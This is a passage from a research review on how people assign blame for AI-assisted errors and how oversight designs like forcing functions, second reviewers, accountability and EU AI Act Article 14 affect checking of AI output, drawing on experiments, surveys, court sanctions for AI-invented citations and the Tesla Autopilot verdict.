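People also blamed humans more than AIs for the same choice. In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated this person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. They rated the blame of an AI that gave the innocent instruction at about 26, compared with 50 for a human who gave it.

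*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) did not find such a double standard. Across three studies with 628 people, onlookers blamed whichever party had broken a rule or standard of conduct, whether it was a human or a machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. The scenarios included driving, medicine and military decisions. The human and the machine acted independently in them, whereas in Carro and Lagnado's scenarios one instructed the other. People may judge a machine as they judge a person when it acts alone, but think it has less choice when a person tells it what to do.

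People can also blame the user less when a story includes more parties. In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado mentioned the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company had skipped its safety tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised after asking it to make money. Ratings of the user fell compared with the earlier experiment, even though leaving the AI unsupervised was an extra reason for blame. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had done nothing different.

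This makes outsiders a less reliable standard for judging whether people blame themselves correctly. They may give the analyst 50 points of blame if they read a short description that mentions only her and her AI, but 30 if it also mentions the vendor, the language model and the software that extracted figures from the accounts. Researchers using outsiders as a baseline would need to show them the full record of the work, including what the analyst checked and could have checked, and have her rate the same list of parties as they do.

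It also suggests that self-extension could affect blame indirectly, though these experiments did not test this. The analyst often explains to her client what went wrong. She will probably mention the AI, and perhaps the company that made it, if she regards it as a separate product, but if she regards it as part of herself, she may say only that she got the figure wrong. Her client would then know of nobody else to blame.

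## Surveys, interviews and documented failures

Most participants in the experiments on blame judged imaginary errors. Survey respondents describe work they have done, and court records describe errors that led to financial losses or deaths. This evidence is closer to the analyst's situation. But nobody randomly assigned these people to use AI or to feel a certain way about it, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

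### Work that people owned and disowned

Wei and colleagues recruited people for their survey in August 2026 through professional networks, social media and university mailing lists. Of the 117 people who began it, 64 described at least one task and 52 finished. The sample was self-selected, and most were heavy users of AI. Of the 54 who said how often they used AI, 65% used it many times a day.

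One respondent had only approved a piece of work and did not consider it their own. They wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." This person had reviewed the output, so people can check work without feeling that it is theirs.

Another respondent, who did feel ownership of the output, compared using AI to directing a human paralegal and added that directing was their job. This is ownership without self-extension, because the respondent likened the AI to another person. Others had given an AI samples of their writing and instructions about their tone, and several felt that this had made it "their AI". This comes closer to self-extension, but people can feel that a tool is theirs without feeling that it is part of them. The survey had no question about whether respondents experienced the AI as part of themselves.

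Some people came to see a piece of work as their own by finding fault with the AI's version. One said that disagreeing with an imperfect draft "becomes part of my own thinking". *AI-Mediated Self* reports something similar among poets, who gave language models little credit but found material in resisting the models' rigid, repetitive lines. In these cases, the sense of ownership grew along with scrutiny rather than reducing it. But a writer can tell that a sentence doesn't sound like her without looking anything up, while the analyst can't tell that an interest figure is wrong just from disliking the draft.

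Respondents also disowned work they did not understand. One barely understood the code an AI had written and expected to be annoyed at having to fix it, because "I don't even feel responsible for it". This person felt too little attachment to the work, which could also lead to missed errors and misplaced blame. By contrast, participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), a study of teams that build software by describing to an AI what they want, consistently saw responsibility as a human duty. They thought ownership belonged to whoever had set the direction, even if the AI had written the code. The findings are compatible, since people can accept a duty in general without feeling responsible for a particular file.

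People may also hold both themselves and the AI responsible. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) asked company employees who was responsible for keeping copyrighted material out of their code. About 89% said they were, and 96% said the AI assistant was, so most must have held both responsible.

### Owning work one could not have done alone

Wei and colleagues also asked whether people could have done each task without AI. Only 42% answered "definitely yes" for the task that felt like their own, compared with 63% for the task that did not. Many of the tasks that did not feel like their own were chores, such as routine emails, that people could easily have done themselves. Some of the work they felt most strongly about was beyond their skills. Two respondents, for example, had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but could not draw.

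People may not be able to evaluate what they own, though Wei and colleagues suggest that some may be good judges of work they cannot produce, as an art critic is. An author can see whether a picture matches the scene she imagined. But someone who can't program and has an AI build her an app can see that the buttons work but not that it stores passwords insecurely. She would miss that flaw in a stranger's app too, because her sensitivity (d′) to such flaws is close to zero, so a researcher would be wrong to attribute the miss to pride in her own app.

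### Approving code that an AI wrote

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the change takes effect. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about how they review these requests. About 78% had reviewed at least ten written mainly by AI. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

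| What reviewers reported | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if they cannot resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
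| Stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents selected about three kinds of checks for both AI-written and human-written changes. For AI-written code, they more often ran or inspected tests and rewrote part of the logic themselves, and less often asked for an explanation. One respondent pointed out that AI-written code has no author whose intentions could explain something odd, so the reviewer has to work it out alone.

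Reviewers were also more likely to find it useful for submitters to state that they could explain and maintain a change when the code was AI-written (34%) than when it was human-written (16%). The share who wanted a named maintenance owner was similar for human-written (14%) and AI-written code (13%). Rahman and colleagues infer that reviewers want evidence that a person has accepted responsibility, and that a name alone is not enough. Wanting this evidence makes sense if owners take more care, as Pierce and his co-authors predict. But some of Wei's respondents owned work that they may not have been able to evaluate, so a submitter could sincerely claim to be able to explain and maintain a change and be wrong.

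These are self-reports, and several features of the survey may have exaggerated the contrast. The question about human-written code always came first, on the same page as the one about AI-written code, and respondents knew that the survey was comparing the two. Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of changes for each question. About a quarter of those who found AI-written changes harder to approve mentioned the changes' size or volume, which would justify more caution regardless of who wrote them.

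Evidence about behaviour is less consistent. Eye tracking has shown that reviewers look longer at some code labelled as AI-written. But Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which labelling revisions as human- or AI-written had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted them. They also cite research on code repositories which found that many pull requests from AI agents received no human review, so no reviewer had the chance to block doubtful changes in them.

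The survey was also about code that somebody else had submitted, which is closer to independent review than to the analyst checking her own report. A programmer might demand strong evidence from a colleague who used AI but accept much less when she wrote the prompt herself. Rahman and colleagues asked which would feel more like a reviewer's failure, missing a defect in human-written code or in AI-written code, but their article does not report the answers.

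### Questionnaires on closeness and checking

A questionnaire could in principle test whether people who experience AI as part of themselves check it less. Yan and colleagues developed a self-extension scale over six studies that could measure this experience, but they did not relate scores on it to checking.

Other scales cover checking but not self-extension. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) presents a scale on which students rate their agreement with statements such as "I verify facts in text produced by generative AI tools against authoritative sources". The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a scale by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. The review also recommends measuring reliance, trust and dependency separately. The analyst, for example, could trust her AI and feel lost without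 it but still verify every figure.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. Participants completed a scale that includes questions about verification, along with a 15-item measure of attachment to AI. But the attachment items cover warmth towards AI, turning to it for company and treating it respectfully. These describe AI as a companion separate from the user, so a correlation between attachment and verification would not tell us whether people who treat AI as part of themselves check it less.

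Self-extension may also come and go. *The AI-extended professional self* (Schneider-Kamp and Godono, 2025) proposes that healthcare professionals could integrate with AI temporarily, for example during breast cancer screening. The paper offers this as a concept, not a measure. If the idea is right, a radiologist might experience the AI as part of herself while reading scans but not when she fills in a questionnaire that evening.

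No published survey appears to have compared scores on a self-extension scale with how often people check an AI's output. If one found that people who felt closer to an AI checked it less, either could be the cause of the other. Feeling close to an AI might lead people to check it less, but people who check less also find fewer errors, and an AI that rarely seems wrong may come to feel like part of them.

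A third factor, such as the AI's accuracy, could also produce the whole correlation. Suppose 100 analysts use an accurate AI and check 20% of its figures, while another 100 use an unreliable one and check 60%. Of those using the accurate AI, 80 feel that it is part of themselves, compared with only 20 of those using the unreliable one. The 100 analysts who feel this way check 28% of figures on average, and the other 100 check 52%. Yet among users of the same AI, self-extension makes no difference to checking. Surveying the same people several times could show whether self-extension or checking changed first, but an improvement in the AI could still have caused both changes.

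### Court filings with invented citations

Court records are a better source on whether people skipped a check. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and AI systems sometimes invent decisions that don't exist. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some cases where AI use was only alleged.

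The first prominent American case was Mata v. Avianca, in 2023. Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT, which invented several decisions, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make cases up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. Both men's mistakes can be explained without self-extension, since Schwartz deferred to a system that he thought was searching real cases and LoDuca relied on a colleague.

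Charlotin lists more recent examples from late April and early May 2026.

| Case | Who relied on invented cases | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Superb Motors v. Deo, federal court in New York | A lawyer, who blamed viruses and malware on his computer | Imposed a $1,500 penalty |
| Chaney v. Transdev Services, federal court in California | A lawyer using Protégé, an AI assistant from LexisNexis | Imposed a $2,500 penalty and required a report to other courts |
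| Ibach v. Stewart, Supreme Court of Alabama | A lawyer | Imposed $17,200 in costs and referred the lawyer to the bar |
| Payne v. The State, Supreme Court of Georgia | A prosecutor and a trial judge | Barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order |
| ARIH Québec v. Santé Québec, Superior Court of Québec | An arbitrator | Annulled the arbitrator's decision |

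An invented case in a filing is unusually clear evidence of a skipped check, because the person responsible either didn't look the case up or failed to find it and cited it anyway. Charlotin also records filings that misdescribe real cases. These are harder to interpret, because a lawyer may have opened the decision and missed the error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that covers both problems by requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

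The courts imposed the sanctions on people. Of the 50 most recent entries in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Nine of the lawyers' entries list a monetary penalty, but none of the 28 entries for people representing themselves do. In most of those 28, the court only gave a warning, ordered the person to explain themselves or ignored the argument. This fits the distinction between causal and moral responsibility. A lawyer and a layperson may make the same mistake, but checking citations is part of a lawyer's job. Some of these cases were unfinished, so courts may have added penalties later.

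Some lawyers blamed something other than themselves, as the lawyer in Superb Motors did when he blamed malware. Someone who saw the AI's work as his own would probably have accepted the mistake more readily. But he was answering a judge who was considering a penalty, so his explanation is poor evidence of what he privately felt.

Lawyers may also check less because they trust an established legal publisher, even if they feel no closeness to its AI. In several of these cases, lawyers had used products made for legal research, which they might reasonably have expected to cite only real decisions. But a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind.

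Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. The increase may be because more people are making the mistake or because courts are getting better at noticing it. The database also leaves out every filing from which a lawyer removed an invented case in time, so it can't show what proportion of lawyers check, or whether those who feel closest to an AI check least.

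### The Benavides v. Tesla verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

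The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what each side accepted and disputed before the trial. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound a warning or use its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and gave only a visual alert.

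In three months, McGee's car had issued 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout on the day of the crash.

McGee's account of his own role shows that a driver can accept responsibility for watching the road and still rely on the car to do it. He told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and he later testified that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to watch for signs. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, and he believed that its safety systems had malfunctioned.

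One of the plaintiffs' experts attributed the crash to McGee's complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. The experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot get distracted by phones, that some had run the same stop sign, and that McGee might have crashed anyway. The court record is therefore strong evidence that he failed to watch the road, but weaker evidence that automation was the reason.

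Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. The plaintiffs had already settled with him, so he was not a defendant. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to prevent the collision (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that McGee had been negligent but criticised the name "Autopilot". He told reporters that other carmakers use terms such as "driver assist" so that drivers don't rely too much on the technology (Michigan Public, 2025).

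According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025), the jury found Tesla 33% to blame in August 2025. That left about two-thirds of the fault with McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Because punitive damages are meant to punish wrongdoing, the total is a poor measure of how much of the crash the jury thought Tesla had caused. If McGee himself had sued Tesla, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School.

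Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

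### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though that person had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the system and the organisations behind it.

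Tesla's defence put all the blame on the person nearest the machine, as Elish's account predicts, but the jury rejected it. McGee also had more control than the term implies. He pressed the accelerator, could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds before it happened. A large share of the blame can therefore be fair even if it suits the manufacturer. The lawyers who filed invented citations fit Elish's description even less well, since they could have looked up each case before signing.

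Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe the opposite pattern, in which blaming the AI shields the institutions that built or used it. Their main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny patients care that their doctors had approved, and that it knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. That defence describes real oversight if the reviewers were free to disagree with the algorithm, but otherwise it would make them a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions they had little control over.

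Killoran and Park argue that blaming an AI can still be informative. For example, people's complaints that they could not change a system's decision suggest that its design took authority away from them. By the same reasoning, the analyst's employer should hold her less responsible for the wrong interest figure if it gave her ten minutes to approve a 60-page report than if she had a free afternoon and access to the accounts.

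Self-extension could make a moral crumple zone easier to create, because an operator who experiences the system as part of herself might accept the blame without mentioning its faults. McGee's words show how hard this would be to detect in a court record. He told police, "I ran the stop sign", although Autopilot was steering. Drivers of ordinary cars say the same thing, so this isn't clear evidence that he experienced the car's movements as his own. He also expected the car to detect a parked vehicle while he was looking at the floor, which is how someone might rely on a second driver.

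## Tests of oversight designs

Designers often try to improve checking by involving people more in the work, for example by asking them to write detailed instructions, choose between drafts or edit the result. Together, the experiments on longer prompts and mislabelled estimates suggest that people who have shaped a report may feel more responsible for it but also be less willing to believe it is wrong. The analyst could spend an hour directing an AI, accept full responsibility for the report and still defend its interest figure when a colleague doubts it.

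The timing of her involvement may matter as much as the amount. If she estimates the interest bill before seeing the AI's figure, she may become attached to her own estimate, which competes with the AI's. If she edits the AI's draft, she may become attached to a text that already contains the error. Leaving her out also has risks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Swaroop and colleagues on "over-reliers", who made less effort when an AI advised them and felt less agency and choice.

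The experiments below tested whether a design changed people's checking, detection, false alarms, sense of responsibility or time spent. None measured self-extension, so they don't show whether the design also changed how close people felt to the AI.

### Accountability for results

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is being prepared to explain one's actions to someone else. He found only two earlier experiments on accountability and automation. In one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people working with an automated aid made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They made fewer omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and fewer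 commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid.

Missing an aid's mistakes lowers both accuracy and overall performance, so anyone who has to explain either one has a reason to look for those mistakes. Accountability for something else could discourage people from looking. If the analyst's employer only asks her why a report was late, she has a reason not to open the accounts.

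*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the experiment found no such difference among students who were held accountable. An error could be missing an enemy or mistaking a friend for one, so the total number of errors doesn't show whether accountability reduced misses, false alarms or both.

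Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance in simulated flights. This may be because pilots are already accountable for their passengers' safety at work. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

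Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, provides evidence on the feeling of responsibility itself. Eighty students worked at a simulated flight console, half of them with an aid that announced events needing a response. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission and commission errors. However, they reported this feeling after the flights, so they may have been describing how they had relied on the aid rather than a feeling that caused them to rely on it.

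Accountability can also change behaviour without improving the joint result. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the player's and partner's individual scores, but not in the combined score or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that people who expected to justify their strategy took more time. The players had no AI errors to catch. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which matters for someone who signs a report every week.

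### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance, for example by making people decide before they see an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three such designs. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others, depending on the design, had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

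The table combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, and covers the 199 people in the analysis.

| Result | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |

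Forcing people to think helped them catch the AI's errors, but on meals where the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so they must have done slightly worse on meals where the AI was right. A rough estimate from the adjusted averages in the table is that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Some of the improvement in catching errors therefore seems to have meant rejecting good advice as well.

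People rated the system as more complex with forcing designs, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Buçinca and her co-authors warn that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% for the others. The groups differed more clearly on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement.

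Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment with 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, doctors supervised a diagnostic AI that malfunctioned. Requiring them to assess the case independently took more time but did not improve their oversight.

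One explanation is that forcing can only bring out ability people already have. The highest-carbohydrate ingredient was visible in each photograph, and people without AI found it about half the time on the meals that the AI got wrong. If a doctor can't tell from her own assessment that a system has malfunctioned, making her assess the case first will not help her notice. Estimating the interest bill before seeing the AI's figure would help the analyst catch an error only if she knew roughly how much the company owed and at what rate.

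Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on longer documents, more like the analyst's report. An AI produced a plan and then a draft for each of five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing or irrelevant step. The 214 participants first rated whether the work was ready to use. Some then identified assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both and some did neither. Finally, all participants wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the errors.

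People who identified assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the group that received no prompt. The prompts did not significantly affect overall mental workload. People found doing both exercises more helpful than doing either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

A further analysis in the same article, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the raw results in two ways. In the adjusted results, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt, even though the group given that prompt had the highest raw accuracy. Adjusted accuracy was also higher on the faulty drafts, the reverse of the raw results. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had mistakenly measured the odds of inaccurate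 feedback, and the assumptions prompt would then have been better than no prompt. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is better evidence that the choice of prompt matters than that prompting works.

Giving people more to think about can make them worse at checking. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged a language model's answers to difficult specialist questions, and some received AI-written research guidelines. The guidelines did not improve their judgements, and people who received them did worse on all three main measures in the first wave of the experiment. The researchers suggest that the guidelines may have divided people's attention or sent them in unhelpful directions.

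Prompts may work better if they appear only when people need them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations of why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing them all the time helped less, and in one task it left highly trusting users worse off than showing none. The researchers suggest that people examine such explanations less closely when they always appear.

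Other designs reduce how much people hand over to an AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that learners offloaded less thinking to an AI assistant when they received metacognitive feedback, which is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. Learners offered a reward used the assistant less, but requests for complete answers still accounted for 62.8% of items. Less offloading leaves fewer AI answers to check, but people may not check the remaining ones any better. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received both payment and feedback, so a reward may need to come with information about mistakes.

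### Links to evidence and records of AI text

Explanations are a common alternative to forcing, but *AI Watchdog* reports that in five experiments with 731 people, they reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This fits the earlier example, where checking a figure takes the analyst 10 minutes but would save her only 3 on average. A link that opened the accounts at the right line and cut the check to 1 minute would make it worthwhile, however she felt about the AI.

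Links can also help people distinguish good advice from bad. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an experiment in which Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Someone still has to open the source to check that it exists and supports the claim. Invented citations have ended up in court filings because nobody did.

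A provenance record shows which parts of a document came from an AI. Zindulka's participants often misremembered the source of an idea after a week, so software would need to record it at the time. No one appears to have tested whether such records help people catch errors. In the experiment by Khojah and her colleagues, reviewers looked longer at labelled code, but the researchers did not assess whether the reviewers found more faults.

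A record of wording alone would also miss much of an AI's influence. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent had 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion for at least one task. People reported using the suggestion in 37 of the 47 responses written with one. They mentioned using it for direction in 22 of those 37, and for wording or paraphrasing in only 10. If the AI had led the analyst to focus on currency risk, a record that marked only copied sentences would not show that. She would need a record of the whole conversation, including the suggestions she put into her own words.

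Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show how closely a draft resembles AI text the writer has saved. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. They became more aware of reusing AI text, and one tried to lower the bars. Another decided from the bars that he or she could rely on the AI more.

A writer can notice that her text is similar to the AI's without checking it. The analyst could lower the bars by rewriting the AI's paragraph and still leave the interest figure uncorrected. Rewriting could also make her more likely to forget the source later, as Zindulka's participants often did. The trial had four students and no planted errors, so it can't show whether the editor increases or reduces mistakes in a finished document.

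### A second reviewer

Independent review avoids some of these problems, but its value depends on whether the reviewer misses the same errors as the user. Suppose each person misses 40% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here m is the share each person misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, or 28%.

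| Correlation | Errors that both people miss | Extra errors caught by the reviewer, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but catches only half as many extra errors when the correlation is 0.5 as when it is 0. Shared trust in an AI could produce such a correlation. If the analyst and her reviewer both believe the AI never gets interest payments wrong, neither will open the accounts.

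Correlation can also arise without shared trust, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and each person misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each person misses 70%. Each still misses 40% overall. Even if they work separately, both will miss the same 25% of the errors, a correlation of about 0.38. Employers could reduce this correlation by giving the reviewer different evidence, such as the original accounts, or by choosing a reviewer with different expertise.

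People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone. If the analyst and her reviewer each relaxed and missed 60% of errors instead of 40%, 36% of errors would get past both of them if their misses were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, 48% would, which is more than one careful person would miss alone.

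Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of correct figures, their mistakes are unrelated, and either can send a figure back, together they will send back 19% of correct figures. Someone then has to spend time rechecking those figures.

Skitka tested whether a second person reduces errors by having 144 students work at the flight console, either alone or in pairs. The pairs did not make significantly fewer omission or commission errors, which shows that adding a person is not enough. But both members of a pair watched the same screen with the same aid, only one could press the response buttons, and the other also had multiplication problems to solve. The experiment therefore did not test the value of a reviewer who checks the work separately.

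Most of the evidence comparing self-review with review by others comes from the experiments on proofreading and swapped arguments, which did not involve AI. No published experiment appears to have given the same faulty AI-assisted report to both the person who directed the AI and a colleague.

### Article 14 and awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and in assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on the system automatically), interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. These requirements apply as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. The analyst's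 report would probably fall outside them because it concerns a company's debts rather than an individual's.

Under the Act as the European Union adopted it in 2024, these requirements were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates hold only if that proposal did not become law.

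In Skitka's experiment with pairs, explaining the bias to students worked better than ordering them to check. Students who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with standard training. A third group, told only that they must verify every instruction, did not do significantly better than the standard group. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help either.

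However, the explanation did not reduce omission errors. A wrong instruction may remind people of the warning, but when the aid gives no alert, they have nothing to question. Learning about automation bias might make the analyst more likely to doubt a surprising interest figure, but she could still miss a risk that the AI had left out.

Article 14 also assumes that overseers know which output comes from the system. Someone who believes an AI's idea was her own has no reason to apply a warning about AI to it. Awareness of automation bias could therefore help least when self-extension or source confusion is strongest, although researchers have not tested this.

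The Article also requires extra checks for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Separate confirmation is closer to independent review than Skitka's pairs were, but the two people could still make related mistakes if they compare the same blurred photographs.

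### Naming a responsible person

Naming someone as responsible can encourage her to check, but it does not give her the means to do it. Suppose the analyst has one hour to approve a report containing 60 figures, and each takes 10 minutes to check, so she can check only six. If one figure is wrong and she chooses at random, she has a 10% chance of finding it. Accountability might lead her to choose the figures that matter most, but she would still need ten hours to check them all.

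Checking also depends on the reviewer's knowledge and power. A reviewer who cannot understand the accounts will miss errors however responsible she feels, and one who cannot delay the report may find an error but be unable to keep it from being published. Her name on the report would then mainly identify someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite being aware of such evidence. It associates the weak form with negligence by the operator. That judgement would not apply if the analyst had no time to open the accounts, because the evidence would not have been readily accessible.

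Employers and developers also influence whether people check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that overreliance comes partly from incentives built into the way people work with AI, so it can't be only the user's fault. After forcing failed to help doctors notice a malfunctioning AI, the researchers in that experiment suggested that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability with doctors, because they could monitor a system across many patients. A hospital that sees the same odd diagnosis in 200 patients can tell that the system has failed more easily than a doctor who sees it once.

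Users could still set themselves some rules. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "role check", in which people decide before they begin whether an AI is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. It also suggests independent checks in proportion to the stakes, and a minimum delay before important decisions. The role check is relevant to self-extension because people doing it have to think of the AI as separate from themselves. The article does not test whether these proposals reduce errors.

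### Design choices ranked by evidence

The ranking below gives most weight to experiments that counted how often people accepted wrong output. "Yes" in the last column means that the reason for using a design does not depend on self-extension, not that the design has been shown to work for every kind of task.

| Design choice | Evidence | Main cost or limit | Useful whatever the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
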